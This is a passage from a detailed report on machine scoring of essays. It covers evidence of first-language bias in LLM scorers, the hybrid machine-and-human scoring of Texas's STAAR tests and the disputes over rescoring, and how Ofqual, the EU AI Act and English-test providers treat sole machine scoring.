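*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent study of first language. It used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed scored them with Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, after fine-tuning it on 480 other essays. The public collection gives only a band for each essay: low (1 to 2 out of 5), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model put 78% of the essays in the right band, with a QWK of 0.70.

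Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The gap averaged 0.33 points among medium-band essays, 0.30 among high-band essays and 0.21 among low-band ones. The model placed about 52% of the European-language writers' low-band essays in a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian writers'.

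The fine-tuning essays do not explain the pattern. They included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed suggests that the European-language writers may have been better within each band, since a band covers a wide range of quality. Or the model may respond to features of the writing, such as sentence structure or typical errors, that are associated with a first language but should not affect the score.

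The first explanation probably accounts for a good deal of the gap. Raters placed 43% of the European-language essays in the high band but only 22% of the East Asian ones, so European-language essays in that band are likely to be further above its lower limit. Rater errors add to the effect, because an essay that got a low score by bad luck is more likely to come from the stronger group, and a good machine would score it higher. If each group's scores follow a bell curve and the human scores have a reliability of 0.8, a rough calculation suggests that an unbiased machine would still show about half the observed gap in the low and medium bands and most of it in the high band. The rest could be bias. The same problem affects any test that compares students with equal human scores.

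Other studies of second-language writing disagree about which groups gain. Gayed describes research by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored all four language groups more leniently than human raters did. The gap was largest for German speakers (SMD 0.29). *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested scoring models on essays for a French certificate and found no difference by gender or language, either on the main collection or on a separate one used to test how well the models generalised. Small biases by language appeared only on essays where the human raters agreed weakly.

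### What a model can infer about the writer

A machine can treat groups differently even without data on who wrote an essay, because the writing itself contains clues. In 2024 Kwako and Ormerod fine-tuned a language model called XLNet to score essays and found that they could predict students' demographic background from its internal calculations, although they had not trained the model to identify it.

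Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested GPT-4o with 5,592 essays on six topics by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay. It could answer "uncertain", and did so for about 92% of essays when asked about gender. When asked about first language, it nearly always gave an answer, and was correct about 82% of the time.

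Native speakers wrote 90% of the essays, so a program that always answered "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o overall. GPT-4o was less accurate than this rule on five of the six topics. The exception was distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, against 75% for the rule. The evidence that GPT-4o can recognise non-native writers therefore comes mainly from one topic.

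Yang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's scoring errors for native and non-native writers. On a scale from 1 to 6, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers when it had guessed first language correctly, and 0.04 points smaller when it had guessed wrongly or was uncertain. The researchers found little sign of bias by gender.

The correct guesses do not show that GPT-4o scored students differently because of their background. The non-native writers it recognised probably made more errors typical of learners, and the native writers it took for non-native probably wrote unusual English too. Grouping the essays by GPT-4o's guesses therefore also groups them by kind of writing, which could itself affect the scoring errors. A stronger test would keep each essay the same and change only the writer's first language stated in the prompt.

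Bias also varies with the scoring method. Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4's bias did not differ significantly by gender or first language. In their own earlier comparison of nine methods, engines trained on a single topic were more biased between students of different economic backgrounds than engines trained across topics. They also describe a study of German students in which engines trained only on work by students of high or low cognitive ability were much less accurate for everyone else. A programme therefore needs to test the engine it uses on its own students.

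### When the human scores are biased

Most of these tests treat the human score as correct, so they can pass a biased engine and reject a fair one. Suppose raters give essays in a regional dialect half a point less than they deserve, and the scores have a standard deviation of one point. An engine trained on those scores copies the penalty, so its SMD for dialect writers is zero and it passes. A fair engine would score them half a point above the raters, and it would fail because its SMD of 0.5 is five times the limit.

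To find such a bias, researchers need evidence that does not depend on the original scores. They can have experts rescore a sample, compare scores with students' other work, or rewrite essays as Jadhav and colleagues did. ETS has acknowledged a related weakness in its field, a shortage of published research on how raters think as they score, which it says could weaken confidence in machines that imitate them.

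Evidence on dialect is thin. The gap for African American test-takers on the GRE's argument essays does not measure the effect of dialect, because ethnicity is only loosely related to how a person writes in an exam. *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for measuring bias in language models' assessment of student essays, and other researchers could apply it to dialects.

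There is even less evidence on disability. The GRE comparisons and the studies by Gayed and by Yang and colleagues do not give separate results for disabled students. A student with dyslexia may make many spelling mistakes, and a student who types slowly may write less, so an engine that counts errors and words will take points off both, regardless of the quality of their ideas. Spelling mistakes can also keep a machine from recognizing the content. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* includes an essay whose writer spelled "mon sac" (my bag) as "mont sanc" and "carte d'identité" (identity card) as "cate d'idantite". A French reader can sound the words out, but a program that looks for particular words may not find them. The study recommends against relying on a single automated system.

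Machines can also be fairer than some raters. A machine that scores each essay separately is not influenced by the previous essay, or by handwriting when the work is typed. It also applies the same severity to everyone. In the 2012 comparison, e-rater's scores on the issue essays correlated more closely with a rater's than a second rater's did, for every gender and ethnic group. That means less random error for those groups, but not necessarily less bias, since raters and e-rater could share a preference that put one group at a disadvantage.

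### What happens to writing and teaching

Once students and teachers know what raises a score, they have a reason to practise it and less reason to practise what the machine does not measure. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), opens with a student's objection that a computer could not measure qualities such as reasoning, evidence and convincing argument. According to an NCTE annotated bibliography, Herrington and Moran submitted writing to two scoring programs and warned that machine scoring may teach students that the surface features of language matter more than content or the relationship between writer and reader.

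That warning has some basis in how trained engines score. The second version of e-rater gave no extra credit for a fourth main point, so a teacher preparing students for it had a reason to teach the five-paragraph essay. Human raters also reward length and familiar structures, so they create some of the same incentives. But an engine applies one formula to every essay, which makes the effect of a trick more predictable.

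The memorised passages in GRE essays from China are the closest thing to direct evidence that students write for the machine, but they are ambiguous. The reported scores came from people, so students had no direct reason to write for e-rater, and coaching schools may have taught memorisation to impress human raters. In response, test designers introduced versions of the GRE essay questions that ask about a specific aspect of the topic, to make prepared answers less useful. ETS also developed software that finds text very similar to another test-taker's.

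Scoring by language models may change what students practise. If a model gives less credit for length and takes off more for informal or non-native phrasing, students have less reason to pad their essays and more reason to polish them. They can also practise on the scorer itself, and Corsi and colleagues note that students already routinely ask language models to criticise their drafts and estimate their quality. A student who revises an essay until a model's score rises may improve the argument, or may only learn what raises that model's scores. A school could find out which by having raters score essays from before and after it introduced the machine, without telling them when each essay was written or what score the machine gave.

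## State tests in the United States: machine scores with human checks

Texas has used a trained scoring engine on its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), since December 2023. The engine scores every response on the English version of the tests, and people also score about a quarter of them. Students take STAAR every year from third grade, at about eight years old, until high school. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that reaching a minimum score is a common way for high school students to meet a graduation requirement, and that the state uses the scores to rate every school and district from A to F. If a school fails five years in a row, the state must close it or appoint a board to run the district.

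Texas adopted the engine after its tests changed. Starting in the 2022–23 school year, state law capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of a test's points, and the redesigned tests had six to seven times as many open-ended questions. According to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' 2025 ruling in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, a lawsuit over the tests, students wrote about 15.8 million open-ended responses in 2024, and the state had 21 days by law to score and report them.

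The Texas Education Agency published a technical report on the 9,690,388 responses from that spring's reading and writing tests. There were eight tests, one for each of grades 3 to 8 and two for high school English, and each had three open-ended questions. One asked students to rewrite a sentence or two more clearly and was worth one point. Another asked about a passage they had read and was worth two. The third was an essay, which raters score from 0 to 3 for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. An essay with a zero for ideas also gets a zero for conventions.

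### Two models for each part of the essay

When people score a STAAR essay, two raters read it separately and the state adds their scores together, so an essay can earn up to six points for ideas and four for conventions. Cambium, the company that built the scoring engine, trained one model to predict the first rater's score for ideas and another to predict the second rater's, and did the same for conventions. The models use features such as spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features related to the essay's meaning.

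Each model gives a probability for every possible score, and the engine combines these into probabilities for the total. Suppose the first model gives an essay probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for conventions scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the second model gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A total of 3 can come from a 1 and a 2 or from a 2 and a 1, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. The same method gives 0.01 for a total of 0, 0.08 for 1, 0.25 for 2 and 0.24 for 4. The engine chooses the most probable total, so the essay gets a 3, even though the engine's estimate of the probability that 3 is correct is less than half.

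Cambium first trained the engine on field tests from 2022 and 2023, so it was ready for the live tests in April 2024. A few days after testing ended, Cambium retrained the models on live responses that people had already scored, and the new version rescored everything. The engine does not "learn" from one response to the next, as state officials have stressed, but the models that produced the final scores had been trained on responses from that spring's students.

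The retraining used about 50,000 essays and 182,000 short answers. The number of essays ranged from 8,144 for grade 4 to 2,515 for English II, the second high school test, because raters had finished fewer of those in time. The two raters had agreed on most of the retraining responses. Agreement on the portion that Cambium held back for testing therefore overstates how well the machine matches raters, and a random sample of all responses gives better evidence.

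### Automatic zeros and human readings

The engine gives some responses a zero by rule, and no person reads them. The rules cover blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", text copied over and over, and essays of eight words or fewer. They also cover essays that are at least 80% copied from the passage or question, and answers longer than 30 characters that are mostly in Spanish. People score every response on the Spanish version of STAAR.

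Among the remaining responses, the engine sends three groups to human raters:

- about 10% chosen at random, to check the engine's scores;
- responses with unusual features, such as many words that were not in the training sample, or essays on which the two models differ by more than a point;
- responses for which the engine has low confidence, meaning that a separate statistical model rates its score as unlikely to match a human one.

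According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), raters qualify by scoring a set of sample responses correctly. Two raters read every essay that the engine sends on, without seeing the engine's score. If their scores for either part differ by more than a point, an expert decides. The human score becomes the final one.

| What happened in spring 2024 | Short answers | Essays |
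|---|---|---|
| Automatic zero | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Human score, random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Human score, unusual features | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Human score, low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Engine's predicted score stood | 70.4% | 60.8% |

The machine alone decided the score of about 72% of all responses. For essays, the figure was 71%, but that includes some 320,000 zeros assigned automatically by a rule. More than 10% of responses were marked low-confidence because the original and retrained models each flagged about a tenth of them, and not always the same ones.

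The automatic zeros have no human check of their own, because the state removes them before drawing the random sample. The sample therefore makes up only 9.0% of all essays, and 8.5% in grade 3, where nearly 16% of essays got an automatic zero. The state set the rules for these zeros using data from 2023, and a rater would presumably also give zero to most copied or eight-word essays. But nobody measured how often raters would have agreed with the automatic zeros in 2024.

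Human raters gave a zero to almost all responses in the group with unfamiliar words, and the state's report suggests that people may no longer need to score them. But about 3% of the 1,868 grade 3 essays in this group earned points for ideas. If the engine had given every essay in the group a zero and no person had checked, more than 50 students would have lost those points.

### Agreement on the random sample

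On short answers, the engine agreed with the final human score more often than two raters agreed with each other (87.1% against 84.8% on average). Its average QWK was 0.86, against 0.82 for the raters. The exception was the two-point question in English II, where the raters agreed with each other 84.1% of the time and the engine matched them 79.5%.

For essays, the state compares the engine's scores with the sum of two raters' scores, but it has no equivalent figure for a pair of raters. Uto's formula can provide a benchmark based on a machine as accurate as one rater.

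| QWK on the random sample, average of eight essays | Ideas | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| A machine as accurate as one rater, with the sum | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| The Texas engine, with the sum | 0.88 | 0.84 |

By this calculation, the engine was more accurate than a single trained rater on both parts of the essay. The spread of its scores for ideas was 0.93 to 1.03 times that of the raters' scores, so it showed little of the score compression common in general-purpose language models. The comparison slightly favors the engine because Cambium had used about 15% of these essays to train or tune it. It also favors the engine if the engine learned any preference that the raters share.

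Even when the engine and the raters agree well on average, their scores for individual essays often differ. The engine's score for ideas matched the raters' exactly on 54% of essays and differed by two or more points out of six on about 10%. Some of these differences are the raters' errors and some are the engine's.

Low-confidence essays go to people, so the essays left to the engine should be easier than the sample as a whole. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the engine exactly matched the raters' score for ideas on about 58% of the essays left to it. Sending the doubtful essays to people therefore makes the remaining machine scores only a little more reliable.

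### Responses that are hard for raters too

The engine did much worse on the low-confidence responses. Its exact agreement with raters fell from 87.1% to 72.5% on short answers and from 54% to 38% on essay ideas. On the English II essay, its QWK for conventions was only 0.38. The Texas Education Agency concludes that its method identifies responses that are hard to score.

The raters also agreed less with each other on these responses. On average, their exact agreement on the parts of an essay was 12 percentage points lower than on the random sample, and their QWK was 0.27 lower. Part of the drop in QWK comes from the narrower range of scores in this group. For conventions on the English II essay, the QWK between the two raters was 0.32.

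When the engine's score for an essay is in doubt, a human score replaces it, but that score is often uncertain too. Two human readings, with an expert available if needed, are probably better than one machine prediction, but another pair of raters would often give the same essay a different total.

### Results for groups of students

The state also compared engine and human scores separately for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from poorer families and students still learning English. Averaged over questions, the engine's scores were within 0.05 standard deviations of the raters' for every group and every kind of question. QWK for essay ideas was between 0.87 and 0.89 in all seven groups.

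Individual questions had larger gaps. On the two-point question in grade 3, the engine scored every group higher than the raters did, by 0.11 standard deviations for Black students and 0.15 for White students. On the conventions part of the grade 3 essay, it scored White students 0.15 lower than the raters did and Latino students 0.08 lower. Texas judged these gaps acceptable because it applied a limit of 0.15 to each group as well as to the whole sample. The framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer sets a limit of 0.10 for single groups, and the two-point question would have failed it for all seven groups.

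The comparison leaves out every response that got an automatic zero. If students learning English are more likely to write very short essays, copy from the passage or answer in Spanish, they will get more of these zeros, and the state's group results would not show whether the zeros were fair. The state's groups also do not include disabled students.

In July 2026, the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page still listed the spring 2024 report as its latest on automated scoring of the reading tests, so the public evidence on how well the engine scores is two years older than the latest dispute about it.

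### The rise in zeros

The dispute began in December 2023 with the first tests the engine scored, when the share of open-ended responses that received a zero rose across the state. The state gave two explanations. Before the redesign, only students who wrote nothing could get a zero, but the new rubric also allows one for a response without coherent structure or evidence. And most students who take STAAR in December are retaking it after a low score. Lori Rapp, the superintendent of Lewisville's schools, told The Texas Tribune that the second explanation did not apply there, because zeros had also increased drastically among Lewisville students taking the test for the first time that December.

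In early 2024 Texas allowed districts to look at their students' essays that had scored zero. According to the Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), these viewings could not include any discussion of the scoring or of rescore requests because of test security.

The random sample from spring 2024 offers a direct test of whether the engine gives too many zeros, because raters scored the same essays.

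| Test | Zeros for ideas from raters | Zeros for ideas from the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 27% | 26% |
| Grade 4 | 24% | 18% |
| Grade 5 | 47% | 38% |
| Grade 6 | 33% | 27% |
| Grade 7 | 21% | 20% |
| Grade 8 | 22% | 19% |
| English I | 32% | 28% |
| English II | 23% | 21% |

The engine gave fewer zeros than the human raters on all eight tests, which fits the state's explanation that the rubric was responsible for the increase in zeros. Marion, a testing expert, told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that zeros seemed to have increased on human-scored tests too. The table does not cover December 2023, when the engine was new, or the automatic zeros.

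A group of districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on the 2024 tests, partly because of the engine. They won in a trial court, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed the decision in July 2025. Two members of the state's own technical advisory committee had testified in favor of the engine. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, said that automated scoring "does better than what you would have gotten" from another human reader. The court held that a challenge to the scoring required expert evidence, and the districts had called no testing experts, only administrators who found some results hard to explain. The court therefore decided that the districts had not proved their case, without establishing that the scores were accurate.

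### What the rescoring figures can show

In Texas, districts and parents can ask the state to have a person rescore a response. Rescoring can raise a score but cannot lower it. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* lists a fee of $50 for each request that does not raise the score.

Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests to rescore the reading tests grew from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Of the original scores that were raised in 2026, the scoring engine had given 58% and people had given 42%.

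Dallas did much to start the trend. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the city's school district sent in 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and that 35% received higher scores. In 2024, about 43% of some 4,600 did. The Dallas figure for 2024 is larger than the statewide count for reading, so the two figures must cover different things, perhaps single answers or other subjects. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven students went from failing English to passing, which meant some of them no longer had to take a remedial class.

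These success rates are probably higher than they would be if every test were rescored, because districts choose what to send and, with $50 at stake, are likely to choose responses that look underscored. The rates therefore don't show how often the engine is wrong. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports the figure the state prefers, which is that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended responses on the reading tests. But districts had requested rescoring for only about 2% of the more than 3.2 million students who took those tests, so that share was bound to be low however good or bad the scoring was.

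Ordinary disagreement between the engine and human raters would also raise many scores on review. In the 2024 random sample, the two gave different ideas scores to 46% of essays. A person would have given roughly a fifth of the essays a higher score for ideas, and roughly a fifth a higher score for conventions. Because the state ignores lower scores on review, only the differences that help the student count. Statewide, about 29% of reading requests succeeded in 2025 and 21% in 2026, which is about what a second opinion on ordinary essays would produce. In England, where people do the original scoring, about a quarter of challenges to grades succeed.

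The fall from 29% to 21% would be expected if districts had begun to send weaker cases. Allison Matney, of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to superintendents hearing about the process from one another and the press.

The engine produced about 72% of scores in 2024, but machine scores accounted for only 58% of corrections. On those proportions, human scores were nearly twice as likely to be corrected as machine scores.

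That does not prove the engine is the better scorer, because the system sends raters the responses that are hardest to score, where a new reader is most likely to disagree. The comparison also changes if districts sent in machine scores for rescoring at a different rate than human scores. To compare the two fairly, the state could take a random sample of both kinds of score, have several raters score each response without seeing the original score, and count changes down as well as up.

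In 2025, Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores. Nearly 40% rose by at least four points on the ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent in gained points. Districts chose which tests to send, which can explain some of the gains, but in the 2024 random sample the engine and the raters differed by two or more points on ideas for only 7% of third-grade essays. The 2025 gains are too large for ordinary disagreement to explain, so something probably went wrong with third-grade scoring that year. The figures don't show whether the problem was the engine, the raters whose scores it learned from, or how people applied the rubric on review. Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, asked "What happened in third grade?", and a technical report for 2025 like the one for 2024 could answer that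 question.

School ratings also changed in Arlington, where the district appealed because it thought some writing scores were too low. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that six of its schools rose by a letter grade and 38 others gained points. Ratings don't account for scoring error, so it can raise or lower the grade of a school near a boundary. Poorer families are less likely to risk $50 on a review, as the Thomas Jefferson principal pointed out, so a student's chance of a second reading depends on whether the district is willing to pay.

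A larger correction in 2026 added credit for about 27,200 students on questions that ask for a typed word, number or phrase, after experts reviewed more than 1.6 million tests. The state's spokesperson said the engine had scored none of those answers (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*).

The state has since made some reviews automatic. According to the Texas Education Agency's bulletin *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (2026), people now rescore the essays of students who are within one point of the next performance level. This began with the December 2025 tests, though the bulletin notes that a new law would have required it only from 2027–28. The policy puts the extra reading where a point matters most and is free for families. But students just above a boundary do not get a second reading, so chance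 differences between readers can lift students into a higher level and will almost never drop them into a lower one. The share of students at the higher levels should rise slightly even if nobody writes better.

### Errors that random checks miss

Massachusetts also uses a machine to score essays on its state tests. In 2025 about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays got the wrong score, and a teacher discovered the error.

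An error that affects 0.19% of essays is very hard to find with random checks. If a state had people rescore 10% of 750,000 essays, the sample of 75,000 would include about 140 faulty ones. If each was scored three points too low, the average would fall by less than 0.01 points, which nobody would notice in a daily summary. Looking for large gaps on individual essays would not help much either. If the engine and raters differed by two or more points as often as they do when scoring ideas in Texas, about 7,000 essays unaffected by the error would also have gaps of that size. A teacher who reads one class's essays and knows how those students write is more likely to notice a score that makes no sense.

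Texas checks the engine against raters every day while it is scoring. The state told The Austin Chronicle (Seamon, 2026) that if the engine does not match human scoring well enough, the state pauses scoring, retrains the engine and rescores the affected responses. The daily checks should catch a fault that affects a whole question, but not one as small as the Massachusetts error. David DeMatthews, who studies education policy at the University of Texas, told Seamon he worries that over time "people stop checking".

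New Jersey also combines machine scoring with human reading. It belonged to PARCC, a group of states that shared tests, and Texas took its limit on exact agreement from PARCC's 2015 trial of automated scoring. In 2026 New Jersey moved to adaptive tests, which choose each question based on a student's earlier answers. Because students then see different questions, there may be fewer human-scored responses to each question from the live test for training or checking an engine.

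### What hybrid scoring costs

Texas estimates that having people score everything would take four to five times as many raters, delay results, and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The savings so far seem smaller. A state representative told Seamon that the state cut its hiring of raters by almost 10,000 from 2023 to 2024, from about 15,000, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. The state's director of student assessment had earlier given The Texas Tribune much lower numbers, about 6,000 temporary raters in 2023 and fewer than 2,000 needed in 2024. The two counts may cover different tests.

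A saving of $9.8 million is about 62 cents for each of the 15.8 million open-ended responses in 2024. Some costs have moved to the districts. At $50 each, the roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests in 2026 would cost about $2.6 million, more than a quarter of the state's annual saving. Neither figure includes the time school staff spend choosing which responses to send.

Texas will face more pressure to score quickly. Region 4 ESC's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026), a briefing from a Texas regional service center, says that a new test will replace STAAR in 2027–28 and that schools will get results within two business days. Students will take the writing part between April 1 and 15. In 2024, Cambium retrained the engine on live responses a few days after testing ended, so a two-day deadline for the writing scores would leave no time for that step or for many human readings. If students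 take the writing part well before the rest of the test, the state could still retrain the engine and have people read many of the responses.

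## What exam bodies allow, and their reasons

Outside the American state tests, exam bodies use machines in one of four ways. A machine may score a response alone, with no human rater. Its score may count alongside one human rater's. It may serve as a check on human raters, with only their scores counting toward the result. Or it may give feedback that has no effect on the result.

| Test or exam body | Machine's job | People's part |
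|---|---|---|
| Duolingo English Test | Sole scorer | Experts monitor the statistics of the scores |
| PTE Academic, Pearson's English test | Sole scorer of most tasks; one of two scorers on seven task types since August 2025 | Raters judge the content of answers to those seven |
| New Zealand's national writing test | Scores most essays | People rescore essays near the pass mark |
| TOEFL, ETS's English test | One of two scorers (the arrangement before a redesign in January 2026) | A rater also scores the essays |
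| GRE | Check on human raters | Only the raters' scores count |
| England's GCSEs and A levels | Check on human raters, in trials | Examiners decide the scores |
| Australia's NAPLAN writing test | None | Raters score every essay |
| Singapore's Markly | Feedback only | Teachers decide any grade |
| Universities | No common rule | Staff usually decide |

The same scoring engine can have different roles on different exams. ETS has used e-rater as one of two scorers on TOEFL. On the GRE, where e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than human raters did, ETS has used it only to check human scores.

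New Zealand comes closest to letting a machine decide a school qualification. Students take the writing test to show the literacy required for the NCEA, the national school certificate. They only have to pass, so an error of several points doesn't change the result for a student far above the pass mark.

At the end of 2017, by contrast, Australia's education ministers dropped the testing authority's plan to have a machine score the writing part of NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy tests. The authority's 2015 trial of four companies' engines had found that they agreed with raters about as well as raters agreed with each other. Teachers' unions objected to the plan, and one of them commissioned Perelman's critique of it. Much of his case was about what students would learn to write for a machine, so more data on agreement would not have settled the dispute.

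### England's rule on sole scorers

Ofqual wrote to every exam board it regulates in September 2023 to confirm that a machine may not be the sole scorer of a student's work. The following April, Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons. Its rules require human judgement in scoring decisions, and a machine might introduce bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Better evidence could resolve the second concern but not the first, because the rules require human judgement however accurate the machine is. To allow sole machine scoring, Ofqual would have to change the rule or how it interprets it. It has left that possibility open by asking for more evidence on sole machine scoring and reserving the right to amend its rules.

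The requirement for a human marker comes from *Section J*, the glossary to Ofqual's rules, which defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who uses criteria to judge what a student has achieved. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from the exam board Gateway Qualifications to its colleges, explains that an assessor must therefore be a person who can make judgements. The same glossary counts a company as a person, so the case for a human marker depends mostly on the requirement to make judgements.

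The rule covers far more than GCSEs and A levels. Ofqual regulates about 240 exam boards, which issue about 11 million certificates a year, many of them vocational. Gateway Qualifications also applies the rule to work that colleges score themselves, so a tutor who let a chatbot decide an assignment's scores would break it.

Under Ofqual's policy, a program does not count as AI if human experts set its scoring rules and it cannot go beyond them. One example is a program that accepts a list of spellings of "oxygen". A trained engine is harder to classify because its weights stay fixed during an exam but come from data instead of from experts. If experts chose the weights for e-rater's features by hand, a board might argue that the engine did not count as AI. But Ofqual's demand for human judgement would probably still rule it out for essays.

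Williamson points to another rule that a modern model would struggle to meet. Exam boards must show that a score takes account of all the evidence a student was allowed to submit. A board can prove that it sent the whole essay to a neural network, but it would need further research to show that the network used all of it rather than, say, only the first half.

Ofqual reissued the policy on 16 July 2026 at the request of the cabinet ministers for education, science and business. Its stated aims now include enabling "safe AI driven innovation and growth", and its introduction is more positive about efficiency and productivity than the 2024 version's. The rule did not change. Ofqual described its approach as the same as before in its notice to the sector, which BATOD, a British association of teachers of deaf children, reposted as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial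 intelligence*.

Companies that sell assessment technology took the update as encouragement anyway. The e-Assessment Association, the industry's professional body, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that the question is no longer whether AI has a place in assessment. It cites a project in which a machine agreed with benchmark scores on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses and referred doubtful ones to people. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the length of the scale, the kind of question, or how often two human raters agreed. On one-point questions, 91% could be ordinary. RM, which supplies exam software, says in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

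### How much human judgement is enough

A board could add a person to avoid using a machine as the sole scorer, but Ofqual has not defined how much that person must do. Williamson calls this a key question for regulators and describes the main ways to divide the work.

A machine could score every response while examiners check a sample. The board would first have to show that the scores were valid, reliable and unbiased, and experts disagree about how much evidence would be enough. If a checker finds a wrong score and nobody can explain it, the board doesn't know which other scores are wrong, and people may have to rescore every response. If somebody can explain it, people need to rescore only the affected responses, but they will judge those students by slightly different criteria from everyone else's, which is unfair. The same unfairness arises when a machine scores most responses and sends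 the difficult ones to people, as in Texas.

Having an examiner review every machine score avoids that problem but saves no labour. The examiner may also drift towards the score already on the screen, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring does not occur if the examiner and the machine score separately and a large gap brings in another reader, but the board then gets an extra check on its examiners instead of a cheaper way of scoring. It also has to watch whether large gaps are more common for some groups of students, whose work would then get more readings. The machine could also score some criteria, such as spelling, and the examiner the rest, although both may then reward the same quality.

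Williamson mostly describes the ban as covering a machine that alone decides a score, but she once extends it to a "sole or primary marker". A board might comply with the narrower wording by having people score one response in four, but an arrangement like Texas's would break the wider rule because the machine decides most of the scores.

Ofqual does encourage boards to use AI to check and train examiners. Boards can also ask its innovation service, opened in late 2023, how the rules would apply to a proposal before they launch it. Tes (2024), a British education magazine, reported that AQA, England's biggest exam board, would compare machine scores with senior examiners' scores on that summer's GCSE and A level answers. AQA wanted to find examiners whose scoring was out of line, and expected to use the method in subjects with tens of thousands of entries. Its chief executive had told Schools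 Week in November 2023 that AI could "mark markers" almost immediately, and that public confidence was the only obstacle.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union regulates machine scoring but does not ban it. Its 2024 AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate learning outcomes, even when those outcomes are used only to steer a student's learning. A classroom program that grades practice essays and decides what each student does next can therefore be classed as high-risk, along with exam-scoring engines.

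The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, train and test it on relevant and representative data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and state how accurate it is. The school or exam body that uses the system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, monitor it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell students that it is in use. Public bodies must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Students can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

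The people overseeing the system must understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and be able to override it. The Act does not require them to read every response, so a system could comply as the sole scorer, which England does not allow.

The Act also has an exception that resembles Ofqual's preference. A system can avoid being classed as high-risk if it only looks for departures from a person's earlier decisions and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The legislators give the example of a program that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. A tool like AQA's might qualify if a person investigates before any score changes.

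The EU has postponed the obligations for systems like these from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will also apply to companies outside the EU, including the providers of English tests, if they sell such systems in the EU or people use their scores there. Ofqual had foreseen that exam boards working in several countries would face different AI requirements.

### The record of the English tests

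Companies that sell English tests have used machines as the sole scorers in high-stakes decisions for the longest time. Pearson launched PTE Academic in 2009 with machine scoring throughout, and universities use the results for admission. The British Home Office accepts a version of the test as proof of English for visas, and did so for several years before Pearson added human raters. During that period, Ofqual was telling exam boards not to use a machine as the sole scorer.

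Williamson offers a partial explanation for this difference. An English test measures the same skill with the same kinds of task, year after year, in a similar population, so evidence collected on the scores is useful for many sittings and worth the effort. A GCSE history paper has new questions every summer, and evidence from last year's questions may not hold for this year's. She also cites Bennett and Zhang, who argue that an engine can be validated only for a particular test, purpose and population.

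Candidates who get a doubtful score on an English test can also usually pay to retake it within days or weeks, while a student who gets a doubtful A level grade in August normally has to wait until the following summer. But a retake is a poor remedy if the scoring engine is biased, because the engine will probably make the same error again.

The long record shows that institutions will accept machine scores, but that is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the scores are right. Universities have reason to like a cheap, fast test, and the providers hold most of the data. Some candidates had learned templates that they could fit to almost any question, and from August 2025 Pearson had people judge the content of seven types of answer, including the essay. Pearson still used machine scoring, but no longer relied on it alone to judge content, the quality that a memorised answer most easily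 imitates.

Duolingo's experts monitor statistics on questions and scores instead of reading candidates' responses. Williamson asks whether a regulator should count this as human review. The monitoring can reveal that scores on one question have fallen, but not that one candidate's good essay got a bad score.

### Do the reasons for a human scorer hold up?

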